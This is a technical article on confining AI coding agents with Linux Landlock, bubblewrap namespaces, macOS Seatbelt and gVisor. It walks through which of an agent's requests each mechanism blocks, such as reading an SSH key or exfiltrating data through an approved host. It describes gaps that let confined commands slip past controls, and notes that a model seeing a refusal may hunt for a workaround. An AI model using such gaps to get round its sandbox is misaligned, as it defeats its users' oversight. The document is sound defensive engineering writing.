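A sandbox's developer can't assume every user has Linux 7.2. Even on a recent kernel, Landlock works only if it was built in and enabled at startup. Salaün strongly encourages a best-effort approach, in which the program checks the ABI version, drops any rights the kernel doesn't support and enforces the rest. If Landlock is missing, his example code prints a message and continues without a sandbox.

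This makes sense for a program that restricts itself to guard against its own bugs, such as a document viewer. Its user wants to read the document, and a partial sandbox is better than none. Salaün similarly tells most developers not to check whether a kernel has fixes for known Landlock errors, because a program that turns off its sandbox over one unfixed error could end up less secure.

An agent's user may be relying on the sandbox instead of approving each command. Under the best-effort approach, the repair job's ruleset would lose its UDP limits on a kernel with ABI version 9. On version 3 it would lose all its network rules, and on version 2 a command could also empty files that it had no permission to write. The agent and its settings would look the same, so the user might not know that anything was missing. Sandlock instead refuses to run below version 6.

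Refusing to run is the better default for an unattended agent, provided the developer sets the minimum Landlock version according to the policy. A ruleset that only protects files from reading and writing is sound from version 3 onwards, and requiring version 10 for it would push users towards running without a sandbox. If the policy includes blocking the network and neither Landlock nor another layer can do it, the agent should stop with an error.

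### Landlock or a container

Developers often put an agent in a Docker container instead. Salaün writes in Landlock's documentation that the namespaces containers are built from "are not designed for access-control" and can't impose fine-grained restrictions, and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted programs can manipulate them. Landlock is also practical for the repair job because the agent works on the developer's own files with the tools already installed, and nobody has to build an image or copy the project into it.

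These arguments are strongest for protecting particular files on a machine that the agent shares with its user. They are weaker when the agent needs to change the system, for instance to install a database for its tests. Landlock can only forbid those changes, whereas a container can confine them to files that the user later deletes.

Sakkinen, a kernel developer who has worked on sandboxes for coding agents, recommends running a simple sandbox inside a container. The sandbox has detailed rules and mainly protects the files in the home directory. The container, for which he favours gVisor, has disposable system files and passwordless sudo, because an agent will sooner or later damage the system it runs on. The no_new_privs flag prevents a command restricted by Landlock from using the container's sudo, so the agent's software has to install system packages from outside the inner sandbox.

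## What do user namespaces hide, and what do they expose?

Under Landlock, a command in the repair job can still find out that the SSH key exists, and a rule that permits a relay's port also permits connections to that port number on every other machine. Namespaces, the Linux feature behind Docker and other container tools, can prevent both by giving the command a file tree without the key and a network with no way out except the relay. But an ordinary user can set them up only by becoming a kind of administrator inside the sandbox, which exposes kernel code that ordinary programs couldn't otherwise reach.

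### Separate views of one kernel

A namespace gives a process its own view of a resource that the kernel manages. According to *Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers* (2021), every Linux process is in a namespace of each type, even when no containers are in use. Normally all processes share the same namespaces, and therefore the same view of files and the network. Four types matter most for an agent.

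| Namespace | What it separates | What a sandbox can hide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The file tree | Directories outside the project |
| PID (process ID) | The list of running processes | The developer's editor and browser |
| Network | Network connections and ports | The internet and the local network |
| User | User and group IDs, and administrator's rights | Other accounts |

### Root inside, ordinary user outside

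Creating most types of namespace takes administrator's rights, but since Linux 3.8 an ordinary process has been able to create a user namespace without them. The rights it gains inside that namespace let it create the other types as well.

According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, when a program requests a user namespace along with others in one system call, the kernel creates the user namespace first. The new process starts with a full set of capabilities in that namespace. Capabilities are the separate powers into which Linux divides the administrator's authority, such as the power to mount file systems. The user namespace owns the other new namespaces. If the process tries to reconfigure its network, for example, the kernel checks whether it has the right capability in the user namespace that owns that network.

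A table translates user IDs between the inside and outside of a user namespace, and a process can write it only once. An ordinary user can normally enter just one line, which maps their own ID to an ID of their choice. If they choose 0, they become root, the administrator's account, inside the namespace. They can then change the sandbox's host name or mount certain kinds of file system. They can't set the computer's clock or load code into the kernel, because those actions affect resources that no namespace separates.

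When a process opens a file, the kernel translates the process's user ID back to its ID outside the namespace before checking permissions. "Root" in the sandbox therefore has the developer's rights and can open the SSH key. A user namespace alone doesn't stop request 2, but it matters because it lets an ordinary user create a mount namespace, which can stop it.

### How bubblewrap builds a sandbox

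Bubblewrap (command name `bwrap`) is a small tool that Flatpak uses to confine desktop applications. Claude Code and Codex both use it on Linux. Codex relied on Landlock for its file limits when Willison examined it in 2025. Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and keeps Landlock only as a legacy option.

Bubblewrap's *README.md* and OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* together show how an agent's sandbox comes into being:

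1. Bubblewrap creates the namespaces. It always creates a mount namespace, and Codex also asks for user and PID namespaces, plus a network namespace unless the command has unrestricted network access.
2. It starts with an empty file tree in memory and adds directories from the host through bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear in a second place. Each one can be read-only or writable.
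3. It mounts a fresh copy of /proc, the directory through which Linux reports on running processes. Commands in the sandbox find only each other there.
4. The new network namespace contains only a loopback device, through which programs in the sandbox can talk to each other. If the policy permits some outside hosts, Codex adds a bridge to a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that decides which connections to make.
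5. Codex sets the no_new_privs flag, installs a seccomp filter and runs the agent's command.

The bridge in step 4 works because a Unix socket can connect processes in different network namespaces. A helper inside the sandbox accepts ordinary network connections and passes the data through such a socket to the proxy's side. Once the bridge is running, the seccomp filter stops the agent's command from creating its own Unix sockets. The helpers add attack surface, and in April 2026 OpenAI hardened them so that other processes belonging to the same user couldn't read or change their memory.

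Bubblewrap's developers say its protection depends entirely on the options passed to it, and describe it as "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy". When a flaw in 2017 let a Flatpak application send input to the terminal that had started it, they counted it as Flatpak's vulnerability because Flatpak had chosen the options. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI are responsible for what their agents' sandboxes leave exposed.

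### A missing file and a refused one

If the file tree doesn't include the folder with the SSH key, a command that tries to open the key fails with "no such file". Under Landlock, it would fail with "permission denied". Landlock can't yet restrict some file operations, such as looking up a file's size or changing its permissions, but a command can't do either to a file that is missing from its tree.

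Mounts also allow exceptions inside a permitted folder, which a single Landlock layer doesn't. The sandbox can hide a folder by mounting something empty over it. A Codex user can make a repository writable, hide a folder inside it, and make a subfolder of the hidden one writable again. Codex can also hide every file that matches a pattern, such as secret settings files ending in ".env". But it searches for matches before it starts the sandbox, so a matching file that appears while the command is running stays readable.

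An agent's model reads the error message and acts on it, so the choice of error also affects what the agent does next. The model can tell from "Permission denied" that a rule exists, and it might look for a way around the rule to finish its task. If the file appears to be missing, the model has less reason to look for a workaround, but it may wrongly conclude that the developer has no SSH key and create one, or write a new settings file when the original still exists. Hiding files also makes access attempts harder to monitor. The kernel treats a lookup of a hidden key like a lookup of any file that doesn't exist, so there is no refusal to log.

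Someone still has to choose which directories to expose. *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, a developer's account of running Claude Code under bubblewrap, gives a script with 28 read-only entries, mostly system folders and settings, and three writable ones, including the project. The author built the list by experiment and recommends tracing which files an agent tries to open. The list omits the SSH folder, but the sandbox keeps the host's network, and the author accepts the risk that the project's own data and access keys could leak.

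The commercial defaults are looser. Codex mounts the whole disk read-only, then makes the project writable. As in Claude Code, the agent can read almost everything unless the user hides it. The user doesn't have to build a list of 31 entries, but loses the main advantage of starting with an empty file tree, which is that files stay hidden unless the user exposes them.

### The repair job behind a proxy

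For the failing test, a careful policy would mount the system directories read-only and the project writable, leave out the rest of the home directory, and connect the sandbox to a proxy that permits connections to the package registry.

Writing the source file (request 1) succeeds. OpenAI's Codex keeps the project's .git folder read-only, so the agent can't change the repository's history or settings without approval. Reading the SSH key (request 2) fails because the key isn't present in the sandbox, but the read would succeed under Codex's defaults.

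The namespaces can't allow request 3 while blocking request 4. They remove every direct route to the network, and the proxy controls which hosts a command can reach, permitting the registry and refusing the unknown host. The network namespace makes the proxy hard to bypass, because a program that ignores its proxy settings has no direct route to the network, whether it uses TCP, UDP or one of the protocols that Landlock doesn't cover.

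Codex treats requests 3 and 4 differently only when network access and its proxy are both turned on, and both are off by default. With network access off, requests 3, 4 and 5 all fail. If the user turns on network access but not the proxy, all three succeed. Even with both on, request 5 passes a proxy that checks only the host's name, and proxies themselves have also failed.

### Kernel code that used to be for administrators

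User namespaces let ordinary programs reach kernel code that only administrators could reach before, such as the code for mounting file systems and configuring networks. Flaws in that code once had limited value to an attacker, because anyone who could reach it already controlled the machine. According to the manual, "root" in a namespace could mount two kinds of file system in Linux 3.8 and eight by Linux 5.11, including OverlayFS, which Docker uses. Each addition makes containers more useful but also lets ordinary programs reach more kernel code.

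User namespaces can be dangerous even if they contain no bugs themselves, because a bug in any of the code they make reachable is enough (Loutfi, 2023, *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*). Ubuntu's article cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed user namespaces that an ordinary user could create. Switching them off would not necessarily have prevented 44% of attacks, since some attackers might have found another way in, but the figure does suggest that user namespaces make attacks a good deal easier. Google's bounty prices also suggest this. It has offered $21,000 for a kernel exploit that needs neither user namespaces nor io_uring, and half as much for one that uses either.

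An agent's command may be able to reach this code from inside its sandbox. A process normally loses its capabilities when it loads a new program, unless its user ID in the namespace is 0. But user namespaces can nest up to 32 deep, and a process that creates another one gets a full set of capabilities in it. A sandbox can prevent this with seccomp, but the filter has to refuse every clone3 call because it can't follow the pointer to the call's options. Namespaces are also a poor substitute for filters. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) reviews a classification of container vulnerabilities in which seccomp, capabilities and modules such as AppArmor did more than namespaces to prevent programs from gaining extra rights.

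### A mistake that Linux is stuck with?

In 2022 Frederick Lawler of Cloudflare proposed a kernel hook that would let a security module refuse a new user namespace. According to the Linux kernel commit message, *security, lsm*, user namespaces are an effective sandboxing tool and aren't what makes the kernel exploitable. But attackers sometimes use them as a first step, so administrators may want to limit them while developers fix the vulnerable code.

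Eric Biederman, who maintained the user namespace code, objected strongly. Biederman (2022), in *[PATCH v5 0/4] Introduce security_create_user_ns()*, listed three common reasons to create a user namespace: to build a container, to sandbox an application as Chrome does, and to run an exploit. He argued that refusing the first two would leave programs broken or less secure. If the kernel only returned an error to an exploit, the exploit could try something else, so he thought the kernel should kill it instead. He also expected developers to go back to setuid root programs such as sudo, which always start with the administrator's rights.

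Torvalds accepted the change anyway. He replied that distributions were already switching user namespaces off entirely and needed something finer than an on/off setting. Torvalds (2022), in *[GIT PULL] LSM patches for v6.1* wrote that he personally thought letting users create their own namespaces "was a mistake", and that "We're stuck with it".

Biederman's worry about setuid programs has some support. Some systems that blocked user namespaces used to install bubblewrap as setuid root, and Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* lists three past vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user become root through a setuid copy. Bubblewrap's developers plan to remove the setuid option. Debian has let ordinary users create user namespaces since its 5.10 kernels, and describes the setting as "a trade-off between different security risks". Turning it off makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but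 leaves some programs unable to sandbox anything.

Torvalds was also right that an on/off switch is too crude, and Ubuntu has since used the new kind of control to decide program by program. Its restriction was optional in version 23.10 and became the default in 24.04. AppArmor, Ubuntu's security module, holds a profile for each program that needs user namespaces, such as Firefox or Steam. Johansen (2024), in *Linux*, quotes Ubuntu developer Georgia Garcia, who explains that a program without a profile gets a default one, which denies it capabilities inside the namespace. The program may be called root there, but it can't mount anything or configure a network.

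Bubblewrap at first got no profile exempting it from Ubuntu's restriction on unprivileged user namespaces. Garcia explained in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that bwrap, the bubblewrap command, comes with Ubuntu's desktop edition and can start any program in a new namespace. If bwrap were exempt, any malicious program could bypass the restriction by starting itself through bwrap. The same ability to start any program in a new namespace makes bubblewrap useful for confining an agent.

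The security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* responds that imperfect protection is better than none. That is reasonable for bypasses, because they only give the attacker the access they would already have on most other distributions. But AppArmor's own code can also be vulnerable. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* reports nine vulnerabilities in it in 2026, with effects ranging from crashes to an ordinary user becoming root. Exploiting any of them required the ability to run programs on the machine as an ordinary user, which an agent has by design.

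### Codex on Ubuntu

On Ubuntu 24.04, AppArmor could therefore stop Codex's bubblewrap sandbox from starting. AppArmor identifies a program partly by its file path, so a profile for the packaged copy of bubblewrap doesn't cover the copy that comes with Codex. After this caused failures, OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the packaged copy.

An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, offered only a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine when a distribution blocks the sandbox's namespaces. The current edition recommends narrower remedies first. On Ubuntu 25.04, installing the packaged bubblewrap should be enough, because that version already includes a suitable AppArmor profile. On 24.04, the user may have to install and load the profile separately. The machine-wide command remains for cases where the profile is unavailable or doesn't help.

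That command lets Codex run in a sandbox, but it also lifts a restriction on every other program. A compromised browser extension or a malicious installer unrelated to Codex can again reach the kernel code that Ubuntu had closed off. Running the command may still be worthwhile on a personal laptop, because an agent with no sandbox needs no kernel flaw to change any file its user can change, while lifting the restriction leaves the machine about as exposed as one running Debian. It is harder to justify on a shared server, where people who never run Codex lose the protection too. The narrower remedies make the command unnecessary in most cases, and OpenAI was right to reorder its advice.

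Anthropic tells Claude Code users on Ubuntu 24.04 and later to add a targeted profile that lets bwrap create user namespaces. The profile applies wherever bwrap is used, so any program that can start bwrap may also benefit, which is why Garcia didn't supply one. It still exposes less than the machine-wide switch, because an attacker has to go through bwrap.

Other software has the same problem. The support thread *Linux* describes sandbox failures in Cursor, another coding agent, as a known issue that affects many users on Ubuntu 24.04 and later. Chromium's developer instructions present the machine-wide switch as the easiest solution, with a warning that it disables a useful security feature. LXD, a container manager from Ubuntu's publisher, turns the restriction off whenever it runs, so a user may have lost the protection without choosing to.

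The riskiest outcome is an agent that runs with no sandbox. If bubblewrap can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, although administrators can make it stop with an error instead. Bubblewrap can also fail to start inside a container, because Docker often blocks the creation of further namespaces. Claude Code offers a mode for this situation that Anthropic says "considerably weakens security" and recommends only where something else provides the isolation. Landlock and seccomp need no namespaces, so they can still restrict files and system calls inside the container, but a developer who wants all network traffic to go through the proxy has to enforce that in the container's own network settings.

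## How does Seatbelt confine an agent on macOS, and can developers rely on it?

Seccomp, Landlock and user namespaces exist only on Linux. On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex confine their commands with Seatbelt, which comes with macOS and controls access to files, the network, processes and system services through a single set of rules. Apple now calls it Sandbox and has told developers for years to use a different feature.

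### A framework from FreeBSD

Seatbelt depends on the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, which lets developers add new access rules to a kernel without rewriting it. MAC stands for mandatory access control, meaning rules that ordinary users can't override. *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) reports that the framework first shipped in 2003 with FreeBSD, a free Unix system. The framework adds roughly 250 checkpoints to the kernel. At each checkpoint, the kernel calls any policy modules that cover the action and blocks the action if one of them denies it. Apple shipped the framework with Mac OS X 10.5 in October 2007, along with the sandboxing module code-named Seatbelt.

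Apple had also considered intercepting system calls as they enter the kernel. Watson and colleagues had shown that programs could easily exploit races between such an interceptor and the kernel, and Apple found the argument convincing. The same kind of race keeps seccomp filters from following pointers. The framework avoids these races by checking a file after the kernel has found it and keeping the file locked until the write is finished. A policy module never receives the data a program wants to write, because the program could still change it.

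### From a text profile to a kernel check

The simplest way to use Seatbelt is the command `sandbox-exec`, which takes a profile and the name of a program to run. The profile is a text in the Sandbox Profile Language (SBPL), a dialect of the programming language Scheme. Blazakis (2011), in *The Apple Sandbox*, and a later developer's guide, *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), trace what happens to it:

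1. A library in the process interprets the profile and fills in any parameters, such as the location of the project folder.
2. The library compiles the result into a table. For each kind of operation, the table holds a chain of tests that ends in "allow" or "deny".
3. The process passes the table to the kernel, which attaches it to that process. The Scheme interpreter stays outside the kernel.
4. `sandbox-exec` starts the requested program, such as the agent's shell, under these rules.

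When the shell later tries to open a file, Seatbelt matches the request to a named operation, such as reading a file's data. It first applies a platform policy that covers every process on the Mac, and then the process's own profile. If either denies the operation, the shell normally gets the error "operation not permitted", and the system log records the refusal. A user can therefore see that a command tried to read the SSH key. Landlock's default logging would not record this attempt.

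Child processes inherit the profile, and no process can remove it. A sandboxed process also can't add a second set of rules, as it could under Landlock. The agent's software therefore has to start a test run from outside the first sandbox to give it fewer rights. Programs that normally sandbox themselves, such as a browser that the tests open, may also fail inside the agent's sandbox.

Seatbelt can give a process more access after it is sandboxed. An outside process can issue a token for a particular file or service, and the sandboxed process can redeem it if its profile allows that kind of token. This would help an agent that needs another folder halfway through a repair, but the sandboxed program has to redeem the token itself by calling a private Apple function, which compilers and git don't do.

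### A profile for the repair job

A short profile for the agent with the failing test might contain these rules:

- deny every operation that no other rule allows;
- allow starting programs;
- allow reading any file;
- allow writing only in the project folder;
- allow connecting only to the proxy's port on this Mac;
- allow contact with a few named system services, and reading a few named system settings.

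The agent can write its source file (request 1). It can also read the SSH key (request 2), because the profile allows reading everywhere, as Claude Code's does by default. One more rule would protect the key. *SandBlaster* (2016), a study of Apple's profiles, gives an example that permits reading a directory except for one secret file. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's users can also block reading of the entire home directory except the project inside it.

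As on Linux, the proxy distinguishes the registry (request 3) from the unknown host (request 4), and the sandbox must block every other route out. Seatbelt can do this without a network namespace because its rules can limit connections to the proxy's port on the local machine. OpenAI's change note *Improve macOS Seatbelt network and unix socket handling* (viyatb-oai, 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex, which limits proxied sessions to local connections and the configured proxy endpoints. A profile that allows all local ports could also let the agent reach a database that the developer runs on the same Mac.

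Sending data to a stranger's account at an approved host (request 5) still succeeds, because Seatbelt sees only a connection to the proxy.

| What a policy may need to do | Landlock | Seatbelt |
|---|---|---|
| Make an exception inside a permitted folder | Not within one layer | Yes |
| Hide a file's size and dates | No | Yes, with a separate rule |
| Limit a connection to one port on this machine | By port only | Yes |
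| Choose which system services a program may contact | By Unix socket | By service name |
| Tighten the rules for a child process | Yes, up to 16 layers | No |

Seatbelt draws finer distinctions than Landlock in most of these cases, and a developer can express them in one language instead of combining several mechanisms. But a Seatbelt profile that denies by default blocks every kind of operation its author didn't foresee, including ones that programs start to use after a system update. A Landlock ruleset restricts only the kinds of access it handles, so a newer kernel adds no restrictions that the ruleset's author didn't test, although a program that starts using a new folder can still fail.

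A bug report to Cursor, *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, describes such a case. The shell zsh tried to read hardware settings that the profile didn't list, and exited without printing anything. Every sandboxed command from the agent failed this way, although the same setup had worked on the previous version of macOS. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer traces the crash to a rule against reading the processor's cache sizes. None of these values seems worth protecting from an agent. These failures are also hard for a model to interpret, because a crash or an empty result doesn't show that a sandbox rule was the cause.

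### The services outside the sandbox

Apple's kernel combines parts of FreeBSD with Mach, a research kernel in which processes communicate by sending messages. Many macOS functions run in separate background processes, which programs use by sending Mach messages. To reach one of these services, a program has to look up its name through launchd, the process that manages them. Watson explains that launchd checks each lookup against the kernel's policy, so a profile can, for example, allow access to the system log and refuse other services.

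A lookup rule controls which services the agent may contact, but it doesn't limit what the agent asks them to do. The services run outside the agent's sandbox, often with more rights than the agent has. If a service has a flaw, or does too much for any caller, the agent may obtain something that its own profile would have blocked. Access to Docker's socket creates the same problem on Linux. A Mac sandbox can't block all such contact, because ordinary programs need some of the services to work.

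Xing, Bai and colleagues (2015), in *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS*, built malicious apps that passed the review for Apple's stores and ran in Apple's sandbox, but could still steal other apps' data, including passwords for iCloud, email and banks. Most of the weaknesses were in services through which apps interact, such as the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Those flaws were probably fixed long ago. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, gives further examples, in which flaws in a file-sharing framework and a storage service let attackers bypass macOS's privacy permissions and its protection of system files. Neither example is an escape from Seatbelt, but in both a privileged component did something that the attacker's own program wasn't allowed to do.

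The services a program can reach may also change without its developer noticing. Chrome's helper processes used to load Apple's frameworks before entering the sandbox, and they kept whatever access those frameworks had already acquired. In a 2020 design document, two Chromium developers, kerrnel and rsesek, warned that a macOS release could greatly enlarge Chrome's attack surface "and we would not know". Their solution was to apply the sandbox profile before loading the frameworks and to list every permitted resource in it. They accepted that Apple's updates would break Chrome more often as a result.

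That is a sensible choice for a browser, whose developers know which code its helpers run. An agent's vendor has to write a profile for whatever compilers and test tools its users install, and each service allowed for one tool is open to every other command too. Such profiles get long. The one for Claude Code takes up about twenty pages in the appendix to a white paper by the security company NCC Group.

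The alternative is to run the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that the same claim is "not trivial to establish" for Seatbelt, where the agent shares the host's kernel but that kernel enforces the sandbox policy. Whether a microVM is safer than Seatbelt depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker is assumed to want and be able to do, and Prasakis leaves the comparison to a separate study.

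If the agent misreads the repair job and tries to delete the developer's photos, a good Seatbelt profile stops it as surely as a virtual machine would. But if an attacker is using the agent to look for flaws in the Mac's kernel or services, the virtual machine has a clear advantage because it puts most of that code out of reach.

### An interface that Apple doesn't support

Apple's manual page *SANDBOX_INIT(3)* marks the function that applies a profile as deprecated and recommends App Sandbox instead. The function has been deprecated since OS X 10.8, released in 2012. *macos sandbox exec* (2019) reported that `sandbox-exec` had also been marked as deprecated for at least two major versions.

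The forum thread *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)* concerns a crash in March 2025. The developers of Lix, an open-source build tool, had generated a profile so large that Apple's profile compiler failed. An Apple support engineer replied that their use was unsupported because Apple has never documented the profile language for outside developers. Without that documentation, the public function is "effectively useless". The developers pointed out that all the browsers use the same library. The engineer agreed, but said that Apple regards it as an implementation detail. Apple's engineers regularly have to choose between improving such details and keeping other companies' products working.

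Agent developers still depend on it. OpenAI's *codex-core* documentation says that Codex expects `sandbox-exec` to be present on every Mac. Prasakis lists several independent agent-confinement tools that also use Seatbelt, including nono, Fence and Agent Safehouse. Chromium's developers ignore the deprecation warning because "there is no replacement", according to a comment in the source code.

Apple also depends on Seatbelt to sandbox its own applications. *Multiple WebKit framework build phases produce "Operation not permitted" errors* (Kilzer, 2026) describes how Xcode, Apple's programming tool, can generate a profile for each script in a build and enforce it with `sandbox-exec`. Apple's own use is the best reason to expect `sandbox-exec` to remain available for some time. The profile language is less certain to stay the same, because Apple can change it and its own profiles together,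 and other developers would only find out afterwards.

### Why agents don't use App Sandbox

App Sandbox uses the same kernel enforcement, but Apple writes the policy. A developer switches it on with an entitlement, which *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) describes as a permission embedded in a program's code signature. Other entitlements give the app access to particular resources. To open a file elsewhere on the disk, the app generally needs the user to choose it in the system's Open dialog. Apple requires App Sandbox for everything in the Mac App Store.

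This suits a photo editor, because its developer knows what it needs when signing it and its user opens pictures one at a time. The repair agent needs rules for whichever project the developer is working on that day, and its shell starts compilers and scripts that the agent's vendor never packaged or signed. A package installer may touch hundreds of files, too many for a user to pick in a dialog. *Build an Agent Harness*, a programming tutorial, also concludes that `sandbox-exec` fits an agent's needs much better.

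App Sandbox may be an option for agents. The support engineer told the Lix developers that code other than apps can use it, and Apple's *App Sandbox* guidance covers embedding a command-line tool in a sandboxed app. An agent's vendor could sell a signed app in which the user selects the project folder once. But the vendor would have to accept Apple's policy and couldn't make exceptions such as the one in Codex's profile that keeps a project's .git folder read-only.

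Some agent users would welcome a supported method. In *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a Codex user describes a video project in which speech recognition needs the Mac's graphics chip. Codex's sandbox blocks access to the chip, so the agent has to ask for approval to run that step outside the sandbox and can't work unattended. The user asked Apple whether App Sandbox, a signed helper program or something else would solve this, but had received no answer by September 2026. The user's fallback was to buy a separate Mac for the agent.

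### What changed in macOS 27

Seatbelt came with five named profiles, including one that forbids internet access and one that permits only computation. Programs could select them without using the profile language. These were the only profiles Apple documented publicly, and it withdrew them in 2026. Janiyan (2026) quotes the new manual page in *sandbox-darwin.c*, a discussion among developers of the OpenSSH login software. According to that page, programs built with the macOS 27 development kit must not use the named profiles, and the system will kill any that try.

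OpenSSH no longer compiled because it used the computation-only profile. A test on a beta version showed that the sandbox functions and their library were still there, as Janiyan reported, and only the named profile was missing. In the same discussion, Tucker (2026) proposed a fix that uses this sandbox only if the profile exists, which lets OpenSSH compile on macOS 27 but leaves it without that protection. Schwarze (2026), who maintains a program for displaying manual pages, removed support for Apple's sandbox. Schwarze worried that users would see sandboxing code for their system and not notice that it had been disabled automatically.

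Apple released macOS 27 on 14 September, according to 9to5Mac. The quoted warning concerns only the named profiles, so it doesn't apply to agents such as Codex, which supply their own. Oddly, Apple has removed the documented part of the interface and kept the undocumented part that agents use.

The same release protects some files without any profile. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai passes on a finding that macOS 27 prevents programs started from the Terminal from reading the data folders of certain apps, including Firefox. This could stop an agent from reading a browser's stored logins even if the agent's profile allows reading everywhere. SSH keys are normally stored elsewhere, so protecting them still depends on the profile.

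For now, developers can reasonably rely on Seatbelt to enforce a profile, but a profile written for one version of macOS may not work on the next. An agent's vendor should test its profile on each macOS beta. The agent should also attempt a forbidden read at startup and refuse to run commands if the read succeeds.

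## What changes when gVisor puts a second kernel in user space?

With seccomp, Landlock, user namespaces and Seatbelt, the host's own kernel still handles the agent's system calls. With gVisor, another program handles them. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018, and it can replace the component that normally starts containers in Docker and Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines). The agent sees what looks like an ordinary Linux machine, but the kernel it reaches isn't Linux, and the kernel's log includes jokes by gVisor's developers, such as "Digging up root".

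### A kernel that is also an ordinary program

The largest part of gVisor is the Sentry, which gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes as an application kernel. It does a kernel's job for the programs in the sandbox, but on the host it runs as an ordinary user program in the processor's user mode. Its developers rewrote Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and process handling from scratch.

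The Sentry never forwards a system call to the host, so a confined program can't make its own requests to the host kernel. If a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without involving the host kernel. If a program waits for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may need the host to pause a thread, but it makes that request itself and sets the arguments. The drawback is that programs can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

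A layer called the platform catches the program's system calls and passes them to the Sentry. A separate process outside the sandbox, the Gofer, provides access to host files. The Sentry also has its own network stack, the code that builds and reads packets. According to gVisor's *Resource Model*, only the packets appear on the host, and all other network resources exist inside the sandbox.

*Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) compares three gVisor platforms. The first uses the ptrace debugging interface, which works almost anywhere but is slow. The second uses KVM, Linux's interface to the processor's virtualisation features. It is fast on a physical machine but noticeably slower inside a virtual machine, which is what most cloud customers use. The third, Systrap, is now the default and needs no virtualisation. It uses seccomp to catch system calls rather than to decide which ones to permit.

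### One file read

Suppose the test runner in the repair job reads the failing test. With gVisor's default settings, the read goes like this:

1. The test runner makes a system call to open the file. Systrap has put a very restrictive seccomp filter on the process, which turns the call into a signal. A handler that gVisor installed then writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry.
2. The Sentry works out which file the name refers to in the sandbox's own file tree. If the file existed only in the sandbox, in a temporary folder held in memory for example, the Sentry could open it without touching the host's disk.
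3. The test is in the project folder, which is on the host. When the sandbox started, the Gofer gave the Sentry a file descriptor for that folder. The Sentry asks the host's kernel to open the test relative to that descriptor.
4. The host's kernel reads the disk. The Sentry receives the data and passes them to the test runner.

| Part | What the design trusts it with |
|---|---|
| Test runner | Nothing beyond what the sandbox's configuration grants |
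| Systrap | Catching every system call |
| Sentry | All programs and data in the sandbox, and the host folders mounted there |
| Gofer | Handing over the configured host folders and no others |
| Host's kernel | The whole machine, including the limits on the Sentry |

Step 3 dates from 2023, when gVisor introduced directfs. Until then, the Gofer did all the work on host files, and the Sentry had to send it a message each time. Google had introduced the Gofer to keep the credentials for its internal remote file systems out of the Sentry, which it assumed an attacker might take over. Files on a local disk don't need those credentials. According to gVisor's announcement, directfs made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast and reduced the running time of a set of realistic workloads by 12%.

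To get the faster file access of directfs, the developers had to loosen the Sentry's system call filter so that it could open host files, and give it the Gofer's power to override file permissions. The Sentry still can't follow a symbolic link or climb upwards to leave the folders it received. According to the announcement, gVisor now depends less on its system call filter and more on Linux's isolation of file systems. This gives up some of gVisor's advantage, because the Sentry can now reach the host kernel's code for opening files. Users can turn directfs off to return to the older arrangement, but file access will be slower.

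### Confining the Sentry

An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls a process on the host, so gVisor confines that process with the usual Linux primitives. The Sentry runs in its own user namespace with few privileges, and in a mount namespace with an empty file tree. By default, a seccomp filter stops it from starting host programs or opening host network connections. Programs in the sandbox can still start other sandboxed programs and open network connections, because the Sentry carries out those operations in its own code.

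Seccomp works much better around gVisor's user-space kernel than around an agent's shell, because the filter confines one program whose developers know which system calls it needs. The filter doesn't have to change when the agent runs something new. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found in *AI Code Sandboxes* that it permits 84 of the roughly 400 system calls in Linux.

The Sentry is written in Go, which adds another layer of defence. Most kernels are written in C, which lets a faulty program write past the end of a buffer or use memory it has already released. Go prevents both errors. The Sentry's developers keep the few passages that bypass Go's protections in files whose names end in "unsafe.go", so that reviewers know where to look. They allow no C code in the Sentry and very few outside libraries, and they test it continuously with malformed input. Go makes the Sentry somewhat slower,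 and it can't prevent logic errors, such as checking the wrong permission.

To reach the host, an attacker would usually need a flaw in the Sentry and another in the Linux defences around it, and the two kernels share no code. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* says that an exploit of the Sentry is "by itself insufficient to escape out to the host", which seems a fair description of the design. But an attacker who controls the Sentry also controls every folder mounted in the sandbox. On a developer's laptop, the project in those folders may be what the attacker wanted.

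### What gVisor keeps out of reach

gVisor's *Security Model* gives the main goal as protection against bugs in the host's system calls. The Sentry implements only functions that many programs use, and leaves out specialised ones for particular devices and file systems. If one of those rarely used functions has a flaw in the host's kernel, a program in the sandbox has no direct way to call it.

gVisor's second kernel, the Sentry, helps most where user namespaces would expose host kernel code to "root" in a sandbox. Under gVisor, "root" reaches the Sentry's version of that code and can change only the sandbox's own clock, settings and file attributes. An agent can therefore have sudo and install a database for its tests. Its changes to system files go into an overlay that disappears with the container, as gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) explains.

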